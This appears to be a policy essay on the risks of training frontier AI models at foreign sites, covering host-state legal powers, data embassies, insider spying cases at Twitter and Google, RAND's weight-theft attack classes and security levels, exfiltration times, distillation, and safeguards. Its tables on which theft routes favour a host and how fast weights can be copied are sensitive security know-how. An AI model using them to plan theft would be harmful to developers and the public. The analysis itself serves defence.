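American law protects users' messages more than it protects weights. The Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from disclosing the content of messages to a foreign government unless that government has an agreement with the United States, as Britain has had since 2022. A host country without an agreement can still order disclosure, and the provider must then break either that country's law or American law.

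A court can order a company to hand over data even when another country's law forbids it. In *Aérospatiale* (1987) the US Supreme Court said that a foreign law against disclosure does not remove an American court's power to order it, and judges in a host country could take the same view of American law. The European Union's 2023 regulation on electronic evidence sets out a more orderly process for handling such conflicts in criminal investigations. A provider can object that compliance would break the law of a country outside the EU, and a court then weighs the conflict, though it can still uphold the order.

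### Data embassies

A host could reassure developers by giving up some of its legal powers in advance, for example by agreeing to treat a data centre as subject to another state's law. Such a data centre is called a data embassy. Estonia created the first one to keep its government running if an attack disabled its systems at home. *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026) reports that Estonian diplomats had previously carried hard drives of critical data to the country's embassies.

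Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to host data there, and Monaco signed a similar one in 2021. According to *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies With Publication of Draft Global AI Hub* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam, 2025), the parties needed these agreements because they considered the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations insufficient to protect a stand-alone data centre. The Estonian agreement makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not search or requisition them.

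The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa argues from Estonia's example that a state can exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory by combining international law with technology, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). The example is favourable because Estonia and its host, Luxembourg, are both members of the EU and NATO, and Luxembourg has little use for Estonian land records. A host might have far more use for frontier weights. IT-Online's *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner as saying that only a few nations have formal data embassies, and that the home country alone keeps the decryption keys.

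Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to companies. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, provides for three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub for its own use, and a company would run an extended hub under an arrangement with a foreign government. Both would require an agreement between that government and Saudi Arabia. A virtual hub would need only a Saudi-approved service provider, and the law of the customer's home country would govern what the customer stores there.

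A virtual hub could cover weights, because the draft's definition of customer content includes software and data, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. An American developer that rented space in one could therefore claim that only American courts have jurisdiction over its model. A developer that ran the hub itself would have a weaker claim, because its own weights might not count as a customer's content.

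The draft would also let the Saudi authorities "take action" over a virtual hub if they reasonably considered that hosting the content might harm the kingdom or another state. They could intervene in private hubs during emergencies, and in extended hubs too unless the parties agreed otherwise, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Customers of a virtual hub would then keep the law's protection for at least 120 days while they moved their data. That is plenty of time to copy weights to another country, but perhaps not enough to find a replacement cluster.

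None of this is in force, as far as public sources show. Semafor described the Saudi bill as not yet enacted in January 2026, and *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide by the law firm CMS, says the same. Semafor also reported that G42, the company building Stargate UAE, was offering foreign governments "digital embassies" in its own data centres. That offer would not obviously protect a private tenant such as OpenAI.

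If a host broke its promise, the remedy would depend on whether the promise was made in a domestic law or a treaty. A domestic law binds the host only until it changes the law or uses one of the exceptions. A treaty is harder to abandon, but normally the home state has to bring the claim, and it might not want a dispute over one company's weights. Even the protection of real embassies ultimately depends on each government's fear of retaliation. When Iranian militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to return it and free the hostages. Iran ignored the order and released the hostages in 1981, after a negotiated settlement.

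The home state must also know about the breach before it can retaliate. Police who forced their way into a data embassy would cause a diplomatic incident, but a secret order to a local technician might never be discovered. The Vienna Convention gives embassy staff who are citizens of the host country only limited immunity. Under the Saudi draft, a bilateral agreement could grant immunities to the staff of a private hub. For a commercial site, the home state would have to negotiate similar protection for the technicians, or the developer would have to keep local staff away from the weights.

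## Spies among staff, contractors and suppliers

A host state can recruit someone who works at the site instead of issuing a legal order. An order goes through a ministry or a court, and the document may come to light later. A recruited employee can pass on information for years without an order, and if the developer catches the employee, the host can deny involvement.

### How a host reaches the people at a site

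Foreign engineers and technicians need the host government's permission to live and work in the country. Officials can delay one candidate's permit and speed up another's, or threaten not to renew the permit of someone already in the job. In the UAE about nine in ten residents are foreigners, so permits give the state leverage over most of the workforce. A technician who has brought up children in Abu Dhabi, or who supports relatives in a poorer country on a Gulf salary, has much more to lose than an American on a six-month posting who can go home.

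Hiring quotas make companies employ the host country's own citizens, who remain under its authority even if they resign. The UAE requires private companies with 50 or more employees to raise the share of Emiratis in skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, to 10% by the end of 2026, although companies in its free zones are generally exempt. A company could meet a quota of that size with jobs that involve no access to the machines. Police can also pressure an employee's relatives in the host country, for example by questioning them or stopping them from travelling. They can do this to influence employees at the developer's headquarters too, even if the developer has no site in the host country.

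If the host country's agencies vet the staff, they learn about each applicant's debts, relatives, travel and past offences, information that would also help someone recruit spies. Hackers whom American officials linked to China stole the background-check records of 21.5 million people from the US government in a breach revealed in 2015. A host that runs the checks doesn't need to steal such records. It can also clear its own agents and reject applicants it cannot influence.

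Builders can hide equipment in a site before the tenant arrives. In 1985 US officials found that Soviet builders had put listening devices into the structure of a new American embassy in Moscow. American workers eventually replaced the top two floors with four secure ones, and the embassy did not open until 2000. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that attackers could tamper with a data centre's cables, cooling or power systems before installation. Maintenance firms have repeated access for as long as the site runs. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, the parent company of the firm building Stargate UAE.

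All these powers have ordinary uses, and a host state that has them does not necessarily use them to spy. There appears to be no public case of a host state recruiting staff at a frontier training site as spies.

### Hosts that spy and hosts that let others spy

A third state such as China could also recruit spies at the site. The host state might not notice, or it might notice and quietly help.

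A host that spies for itself already controls the permits and perhaps the vetting. It has reason to hold back mainly because it could lose chip imports and investment if the home state found out. A host that merely fails to stop a third state's spying shares the developer's interest in catching the spy, and American training and intelligence could help it do so. If the host is serving the third state, perhaps in return for weapons or investment, it could use the same help to warn the spies.

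A developer that catches a technician copying files may not know which kind of host it is dealing with. Reporting the theft to local police would make sense in the second situation but could lead to the evidence being destroyed in the others.

Before the Gulf agreements of 2025, Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, told Transformer, an AI news site, that it would be "a lot easier" for China to steal models if developers trained them abroad. He added that a Gulf host could help China without any theft, by giving it cloud access or training models for it. G42 had already said it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers. That would give fewer Chinese technicians a reason to visit its sites, but it would not stop a Chinese intelligence service from recruiting an employee of another nationality.

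### Counter-intelligence away from home

To find and stop foreign spies inside the United States, the FBI can interview employees, search homes with a warrant and arrest suspects. In Abu Dhabi or Riyadh it needs the host government's permission for nearly all of this, and a government whose own intelligence service recruited the employee has a strong reason to refuse. Background checks are also harder because the host country holds local applicants' police and employment records. Pilz gave Transformer a similar reason for his view, saying that the United States has more limited means to investigate and prevent theft abroad.

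The law restricts American agencies' surveillance of foreigners abroad less than their surveillance at home, which gives them one advantage at overseas sites. They may learn of a recruitment by intercepting the messages of the intelligence service behind it. But they might consider such a message too secret to show to the developer, and they could not arrest the employee without the host government's help.

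### The Saudi recruits at Twitter

In 2013 Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, to manage its relations with prominent users in the Middle East. About half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia. In June 2014 he arranged a tour of the San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close aide of Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. A federal appeals court described what followed in an opinion reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026).

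Binasaker first asked Abouammo to have the prince's account verified, a request that fitted Abouammo's job. That December, in London, he gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Abouammo then used an internal tool to look up the email address and telephone number behind the account. Binasaker paid him $300,000 in three transfers, the first two to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father.

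A second employee, the Saudi citizen Ali Alzabarah, repeatedly looked up the same account after meeting Binasaker in May 2015. The US attorney in San Francisco said Saudi agents searched Twitter's systems for data on known critics and "thousands of other Twitter users" (Fortune, 2019).

Western intelligence officials warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015, the New York Times reported three years later. The day after Twitter's managers confronted him, he left the country and resigned by email on the way, according to the complaint summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. He then took a job at the prince's foundation. FBI agents questioned Abouammo at his home in Seattle on the day the Times article appeared. During the interview, he went upstairs and forged an invoice to explain a payment.

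In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that he passed on the data, because investigators never recovered his encrypted messages to Binasaker. They relied largely on the timing of his searches and the payments.

The appeals court upheld Abouammo's convictions in December 2024 but threw out his three-and-a-half-year sentence because the trial judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors should have brought the charge over the invoice in Seattle rather than California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The justices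 had agreed to hear only that question, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Abouammo v. United States*, so they did not review his conviction as a foreign agent.

The Saudi side recruited both men in California, where it controlled neither the building nor the vetting of staff. It won over an American citizen with money and gifts, so hiring only Americans for a Gulf site would reduce the risk but not remove it. The case is weaker evidence about the theft of models, because an email address is small enough to send in a text message and both men could already look up the data they wanted.

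The same recruitment would have been harder to resist and to punish in Saudi Arabia. Abouammo told the FBI that "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts was one reason he left Twitter. He could escape some of that pressure by moving to Seattle, but a Saudi technician in Riyadh could not. Alzabarah had to flee to Saudi Arabia, which had no extradition treaty with the United States, whereas an employee at a Saudi site would already be there.

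### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets to his personal cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the AI chips Google designs for itself, its systems of graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

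A Chinese start-up was meanwhile trying to recruit Ding as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Zhisuan wrote in one document that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In November 2023, while Google still employed him, Ding pitched the company at an investor event in Beijing, The Wire China (2026) reported. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge at the office to make it look as though he was there.

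According to the 2024 indictment, Google noticed in December 2023 that Ding was uploading files and had him sign a statement that he had deleted them. It found the earlier uploads, which spanned a year, only after it learned of the Beijing pitch and searched its network records.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Before the trial, the judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled that the government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. In August he nevertheless acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He said the evidence suggested that Ding came to want to "make money off the Chinese government" in late 2023, months after the copying at issue, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer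 Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

Ding's theft convictions stand. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria sentenced him in September to one day less than a year in prison, more than the zero to six months in the sentencing guidelines.

According to the judge's findings, Ding was an employee stealing for his own business, not a spy recruited by a state. The case is still relevant to training sites because he took the kind of knowledge needed to build and run one. His lawyers argued that many of Google's employees and contractors could access many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury did not accept this as a defence, but if the lawyers were right about the access,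 a site's operator might also have to show similar documents to many people. Google could reconstruct the theft from its own network records, but a developer that rents machines from another company may depend on that company for such records.

### Knowledge that staff can take with them

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as model designs, training methods and ways to run models at lower cost. The results of failed experiments can be valuable too, since a rival who learns of them can skip those ideas.

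IAPS notes that a file of weights is terabytes in size, so nobody can memorise it. A developer can keep the file on a secure server and limit who opens it, but these controls can't stop an engineer from explaining some technical insights in a few sentences. Participants in a workshop that RAND held in May 2025 said that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

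Stolen weights let a thief use one model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds later. Using the method takes chips, data and engineers, and a host that has its own large cluster already has at least the chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. On that trend, methods one year ahead of the host's own would let a 200-megawatt cluster do the work of a 600-megawatt one. The advantage would shrink as the host's researchers made the same discoveries or other developers published them.

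The RAND team listed 44 ways to steal insights and consulted 20 experts about them. The experts considered human intelligence the most urgent category. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction, planting someone in a job and drawing secrets out of employees in conversation. They judged several methods, such as exploiting former employees, feasible even for amateurs. These ratings are opinions rather than counts of actual thefts. One of the RAND authors also co-wrote the IAPS report, so the two reports are not fully independent.

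The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. This can suit a training site abroad, because a technician who replaces failed chips in Abu Dhabi does not need to know why researchers in California chose a training method. But the training code runs at the site, and anyone who can read it may be able to work out the method. The separation is also hard to maintain when a training run fails and the site's engineers and the researchers have to find the fault together.

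The strictest protection for insights would include vetting personnel to government standards, which a company might not be able to do without a government's help. At a foreign site, the host government is best placed to check local staff, but it may be the government the developer is worried about.

### Shared buildings

In colocation, several companies rent server space in one building and share its electricity, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that an American company could be training a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant that must obey China's intelligence laws. Sara Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Tal Feldman worked as an AI engineer for the federal government.

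In shared data centres, short-term local contractors often swap servers, and a technician or tenant who is regularly in the building could plant a listening device or replace a component with an altered one. Flaws in the cooling controls, or in the software that divides machines between customers, have also sometimes let one tenant see or disrupt another's work. Landlords rarely reveal who else rents space, and tenants have little choice because almost nothing is vacant.

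The scrapped AI Diffusion Rule would also have required data centres to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman advise developers to find out who their neighbours are, since American regulators have no jurisdiction over buildings abroad.

The article gives no example of a tenant stealing a model from a neighbouring rack. By its figures, colocation makes up more than 90% of public data centres but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A frontier training run is large enough to fill a building, so the danger from neighbours is greater for smaller experiments and for inference, which a developer may spread across many rented sites. Even a developer with its own building may share substations, fibre routes and maintenance crews with others on the same campus, as it could at the 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi.

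### The added risk of a foreign site

Developers at home also employ foreign nationals, and foreign states target them there. Abouammo and Ding both worked in California. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area and received a 46-month prison sentence for stealing missile-detection technology. IAPS acknowledges that foreign spies also frequently breach high-security government systems. As with seizure, only the risk beyond what a developer would face at home counts against a foreign site.

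Suppose that 2,000 people at a developer's American offices can read its training code, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of passing it to a foreign state. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a year is about 18%. If the developer then gives 100 people at a foreign site the same access, and each is ten times as likely to pass on the code, the chance rises to about 26%. These figures are invented, but they show that a small group of higher-risk people can add meaningfully to the total risk, even when most of it comes from existing staff.

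Training abroad adds little risk to a developer's insights if the people at the foreign site cannot read the code and the developer keeps its researchers and their discussions at home. The weights are harder to keep away from the site because the chips need them throughout the run.

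## Theft of model weights from a site abroad

A host state can copy a model's weights without shutting down the site. The developer then loses only exclusive possession of the weights, and it may never discover the theft. Even if it does, it cannot undo the theft, because the thief can make more copies and no court or inspector could confirm that every copy had been deleted.

Secrecy also weakens the threat of losing later deliveries, which protects the chips from seizure. Seizing the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus would put $144 billion of the UAE's later deliveries at risk, but copying a model would do so only if someone discovered the theft. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $7.2 billion. That is still many times the nearly $200 million that Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra, a figure cited in *Securing AI Model Weights* by the American think tank RAND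 (2024). The threat could therefore still deter a cautious host, but it would do less to deter one that expected Washington to lack proof or to overlook the theft for the sake of the alliance.

### Ways to reach the weights, and what a host adds

Much of the vocabulary of weight theft comes from the same RAND report. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 specialists from governments, security firms and AI companies, then listed 38 attack vectors in nine classes. An attack vector is a method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

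The table's last column shows the advantages a host state has over an attacker working from another country. This column is an inference from the host's powers, not part of RAND's assessment.

| RAND's class | Vectors | What the class covers | What a host gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software | Little |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Stealing or guessing passwords and keys | Some, through pressure on local account holders |
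| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the login or encryption system itself | Little |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a badly configured machine or a less protected copy | Some, if backups are in the country |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacking AI software, or imitating a model through its answers | Little |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals leaking from machines, isolated networks | Much, through cables and neighbouring land |
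| Physical access | 7 | Entry, planted devices, armed break-in, military takeover | Much, through police, inspectors and the army |
| Supply chain | 3 | Equipment, outside code and vendors | Much, through customs and local contractors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion and planted staff | Much, through permits and relatives |

The host gains the most advantage in the last four classes of attack, which contain 18 of the 38 vectors. RAND's experts also disagreed far more about how feasible these attacks are than about ordinary hacking. The guidance available to a developer planning a site abroad is therefore least reliable for the attacks that building there makes easier.

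The host country controls the territory, so its officials can enter a site as police or safety inspectors. It can monitor the site's power use to tell when a training run starts and ends, and therefore when to look for a finished model. It can also record the traffic that leaves the site on cables crossing its territory, although encryption should keep the contents unreadable. Border searches could catch another country's spy leaving with a stolen drive, but they are little obstacle to the host, whose own officers carry them out.

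The host can also wait years for a careless technician or a badly configured machine, and if one attempt fails, it can try again with the next model. Unlike a foreign intelligence service, it doesn't have to get people or equipment into the country or avoid the local police while they work. Even without these advantages, most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND.

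A host country that steals the weights becomes an obvious suspect if investigators find that someone copied them inside the building. An attack over the internet is harder to attribute because it could have come from many countries.

### Security levels and where developers stand

RAND's five security levels rank a system by the most capable attackers it is likely to stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

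| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Example of a measure RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
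| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights cut off from every outside network |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure does not expose the weights. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state.

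RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. It warns that organisations will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power to run operations on their own soil. A site abroad might therefore fall short of SL4 even if it has the same machines and software as a site in California that reaches it. Even a host state with modest hacking skills can send an inspector into a building that a much stronger foreign service would struggle to enter.

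Developers do not publish the security level they have reached, so the available figures are outside estimates. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 possible for American developers, estimated in *Security* (2025) that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that a few might have started on SL4 and that some were well behind.

The more recent essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) estimates that frontier companies are at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with two steps towards SL4, which the company described in February 2026. Anthropic lets only approved programs run, and it limits how fast data can leave its network. However, it enforces that limit in the network, while SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

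No estimate places any developer at SL5. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, said in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that developers will probably still be short of SL5 when AI systems can automate AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but no one has yet built a facility that meets them.

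In an earlier version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to protect its model weights from theft by state-level adversaries once its models reached a certain capability. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that Anthropic did not seem to be on track to keep this promise, and that no other company had said it wanted to protect against states.

Most of these estimates come from people who campaign for stronger security, and none is based on a published audit. Reporting on OpenAI partly supports them. Five people told Reuters that employees had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information relatively easily, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security. One of the sources said the company reassigned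 a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

If developers are at about SL3, they can expect to stop most criminals but not a determined state, even at their domestic sites. Thiergart wrote in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops. A thief will look for the least protected copy, so a foreign site adds less risk for a developer whose headquarters is already easy to steal from.

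### How long a copy takes

Limiting the rate of outgoing data can slow a thief because the weights are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

| Outgoing speed | 1 trillion parameters at 1 byte | 5 trillion parameters at 2 bytes |
|---|---|---|
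| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 2.5 years |

A remote thief has to send the weights over a connection that the developer can measure. Under a cap of 10 Mbit/s, stealing the smaller model takes more than nine days even if the thief uses the whole connection, and the developer has that long to notice. A thief who uses only a tenth of the capacity is harder to spot but needs 93 days. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve these times but make the stolen model somewhat worse.

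Caps on outgoing data suit training sites better than inference sites. A training site sends out little until the developer moves the finished weights, whereas an inference site has to send answers all day. If users receive a million tokens (word fragments) per second at about four bytes each, the answers alone need 32 Mbit/s. Some of RAND's experts called such caps an extremely useful defence that need not disrupt normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt it.

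The cap does not stop someone from carrying out a copy by hand, because that data never crosses the monitored connection. A portable drive can hold several terabytes, and one that writes a gigabyte per second could store the one-trillion-parameter model in about 17 minutes. The thief needs access to a machine that can read the weights, and also the key if the copied file is encrypted. That access is hard to arrange from another country and much easier for a host that can send in police or pressure a technician. The cap also fails if the host gains control of the equipment that enforces it.

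### When weights are worth stealing

The weights start as random numbers and are useless at first. The model improves quickly, then more slowly. After the main stage of training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, solve harder problems and refuse dangerous requests. A checkpoint from the end of the main stage already holds the results of much of the expensive computation. A thief with good engineers could do the remaining training, but other thieves would do better to wait for the finished model.

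A thief who waits for the finished weights has little time to copy them from a site that only trains. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and the developer removes all copies a week after it ends. A remote thief who wants the final version has seven days, which is too short to copy one trillion parameters at 10 Mbit/s. A thief who settles for the checkpoint from day 75 has 22 days, provided the developer keeps that checkpoint. A site that also serves users holds the finished weights for months.

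The weights are worth most before release, when nobody outside the company has the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most capable and potentially dangerous models are probably those that companies use only internally, some of them without safety limits.

A state with its own chips and engineers has little reason to pay more for stolen weights than it would cost to train an equally good model, and that cost falls fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited a rate at which the computing power needed halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost $100 million to match after eight months and $25 million after two years, even if chips did not improve. The weights would have lost seven-eighths of their value by then, while chips written down over five years would have lost two-fifths.

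Free models can reduce the value of stolen weights even faster. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the best American models but outperforms some of them on certain tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Moonshot made that comparison itself, so the gap may be wider. Once a free model equals the stolen one, the thief gains little general ability from the theft. But an attacker can still search the stolen copy for weaknesses, and may also be able to exploit them in the original for as long as the developer sells it.

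A host that wants a lasting benefit therefore has to steal weights repeatedly. It needs the developer to stay and keep training, so it has a strong reason to avoid discovery and not to seize the chips.

### What a thief still needs

RAND lists only two requirements for using stolen weights: chips to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure of calculations that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

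The number of chips needed to run a stolen model depends on how many people will use it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 13 of them to hold one terabyte of weights. That is enough for a small team of hackers or weapons researchers, but a public service would need thousands. A host with its own large cluster has plenty of chips.

Thieves who have no chips of their own sometimes use other people's. Google threat analyst John Hultquist said criminal and state-linked groups were breaking into companies' cloud servers and running their own models there, according to LB.ua (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report.

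Thiergart warns that a thief can also remove the safety training. The developer cannot monitor how the thief uses the model or cut off access. CBS News notes that running Claude on a closed system helped Anthropic detect people using it in ways that could support biological weapons development. But a stolen model does not improve by itself, and the thief may struggle to produce a successor without the developer's code, data and staff.

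A state may be able to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the original's answers. RAND counts this method, called distillation, among the AI-specific attacks. In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA said six firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In November a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

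Distillation works from any country, so a state that can do it gains less from hosting a training site. But the state normally has to wait until the developer gives outsiders access to the model, and distillation produces an imitation. A host that copies the weights gets the original model, possibly months before release.

### The record of known thefts

The International AI Safety Report 2026 identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. A year later, there still appears to be none involving a frontier developer's closed model.

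RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had already given LLaMA's weights to selected researchers, and Mistral said a customer's employee had leaked its model, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer.

The closest later case is that of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for other businesses. Attackers breached it twice in October 2026. In the first breach, they reached customers' data and some "partially created" models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). In the second, they entered through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research and development machines. In a statement on 9 November, Fireworks listed model weights among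 the compromised data, the Russian business site Инк reported.

Fireworks mainly hosts models that anyone can download, so the weights were probably customers' modified versions, which are worth far less than an unreleased frontier model. The company believes the attackers wanted money and may have hoped to resell access to AI models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. Nobody has publicly linked the attack to a state.

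The case is still relevant to a site abroad because the attackers entered through the company that housed the machines. Fireworks noticed suspicious activity on 24 October, the day of the intrusion, but first thought the attackers had reached only artificial test data. It did not confirm the full list of what they had taken until 8 November, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

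Intruders have also got into frontier developers' systems, though nobody has reported that they took weights. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details about GPT-4. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, but it is not known to have obtained a copy of the model. In July researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI's main code repository, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI says it does not keep model weights there. In October prosecutors charged a Saudi engineer at OpenAI with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

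In the autumn of 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights (Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*).

The lack of confirmed cases is evidence against frequent theft, but it cannot rule out a few thefts. If one theft in ten becomes public, the chance that none has become public is 59% after five thefts and 12% after twenty. The true share may be lower. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to keep a theft quiet, and so does a government that wants to protect the source of its information. Distillation also makes theft harder to detect, because a foreign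 model that resembles an American one could have been distilled from it or copied from stolen weights.

The record is even less informative about theft by host states, because a host can steal weights only from a site that holds a frontier model, and Stargate UAE was not yet running.

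## Safeguards for a site abroad and their limits

Keeping a model out of the country is the surest way to stop the host state from copying it. The other safeguards leave weights or chips within the host's reach but are meant to make them harder to read, take or use.

### Dividing the work between countries

A developer can train its frontier models at home and use the foreign site for smaller or older ones. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a similar division as national policy. The United States would keep frontier training at home and in its closest allies, and offer other partners computing power below that level. CNAS includes Australia and the United Kingdom among the allies it would trust with frontier work.

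This division protects well against compelled access and exfiltration, because a technician cannot hand over a file that is not stored at the site. It also limits what spies can learn, since staff who only run a finished model do not need to see the training code. It does nothing to prevent seizure, because the chips are worth as much to the host whichever model they were running.

An older model is also less worth stealing, because the cost of matching it falls quickly. But customers abroad usually want the newest model, and a developer that withholds it may lose them to a competitor.

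Hosts may not accept the division either. CNAS notes that even close allies are calling for AI computing power that does not depend on the United States. In May 2025 an unnamed American official suggested that the world's most powerful training facility in 2029 could be in the UAE, according to Just Security. If the Emirati government expects such a facility, it is unlikely to settle for older models.

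### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data in a hardware-protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator cannot read.

The developer can also use remote attestation to check that a distant machine is running the right software. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs the fingerprint with that key. The developer's server at home checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. It releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks pass. If a technician has loaded altered software, the fingerprint won't match and the weights stay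 encrypted.

RAND's 2024 report on model weights strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 wherever it is available, according to Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In a paper on inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply the technique to both users' data and the model.

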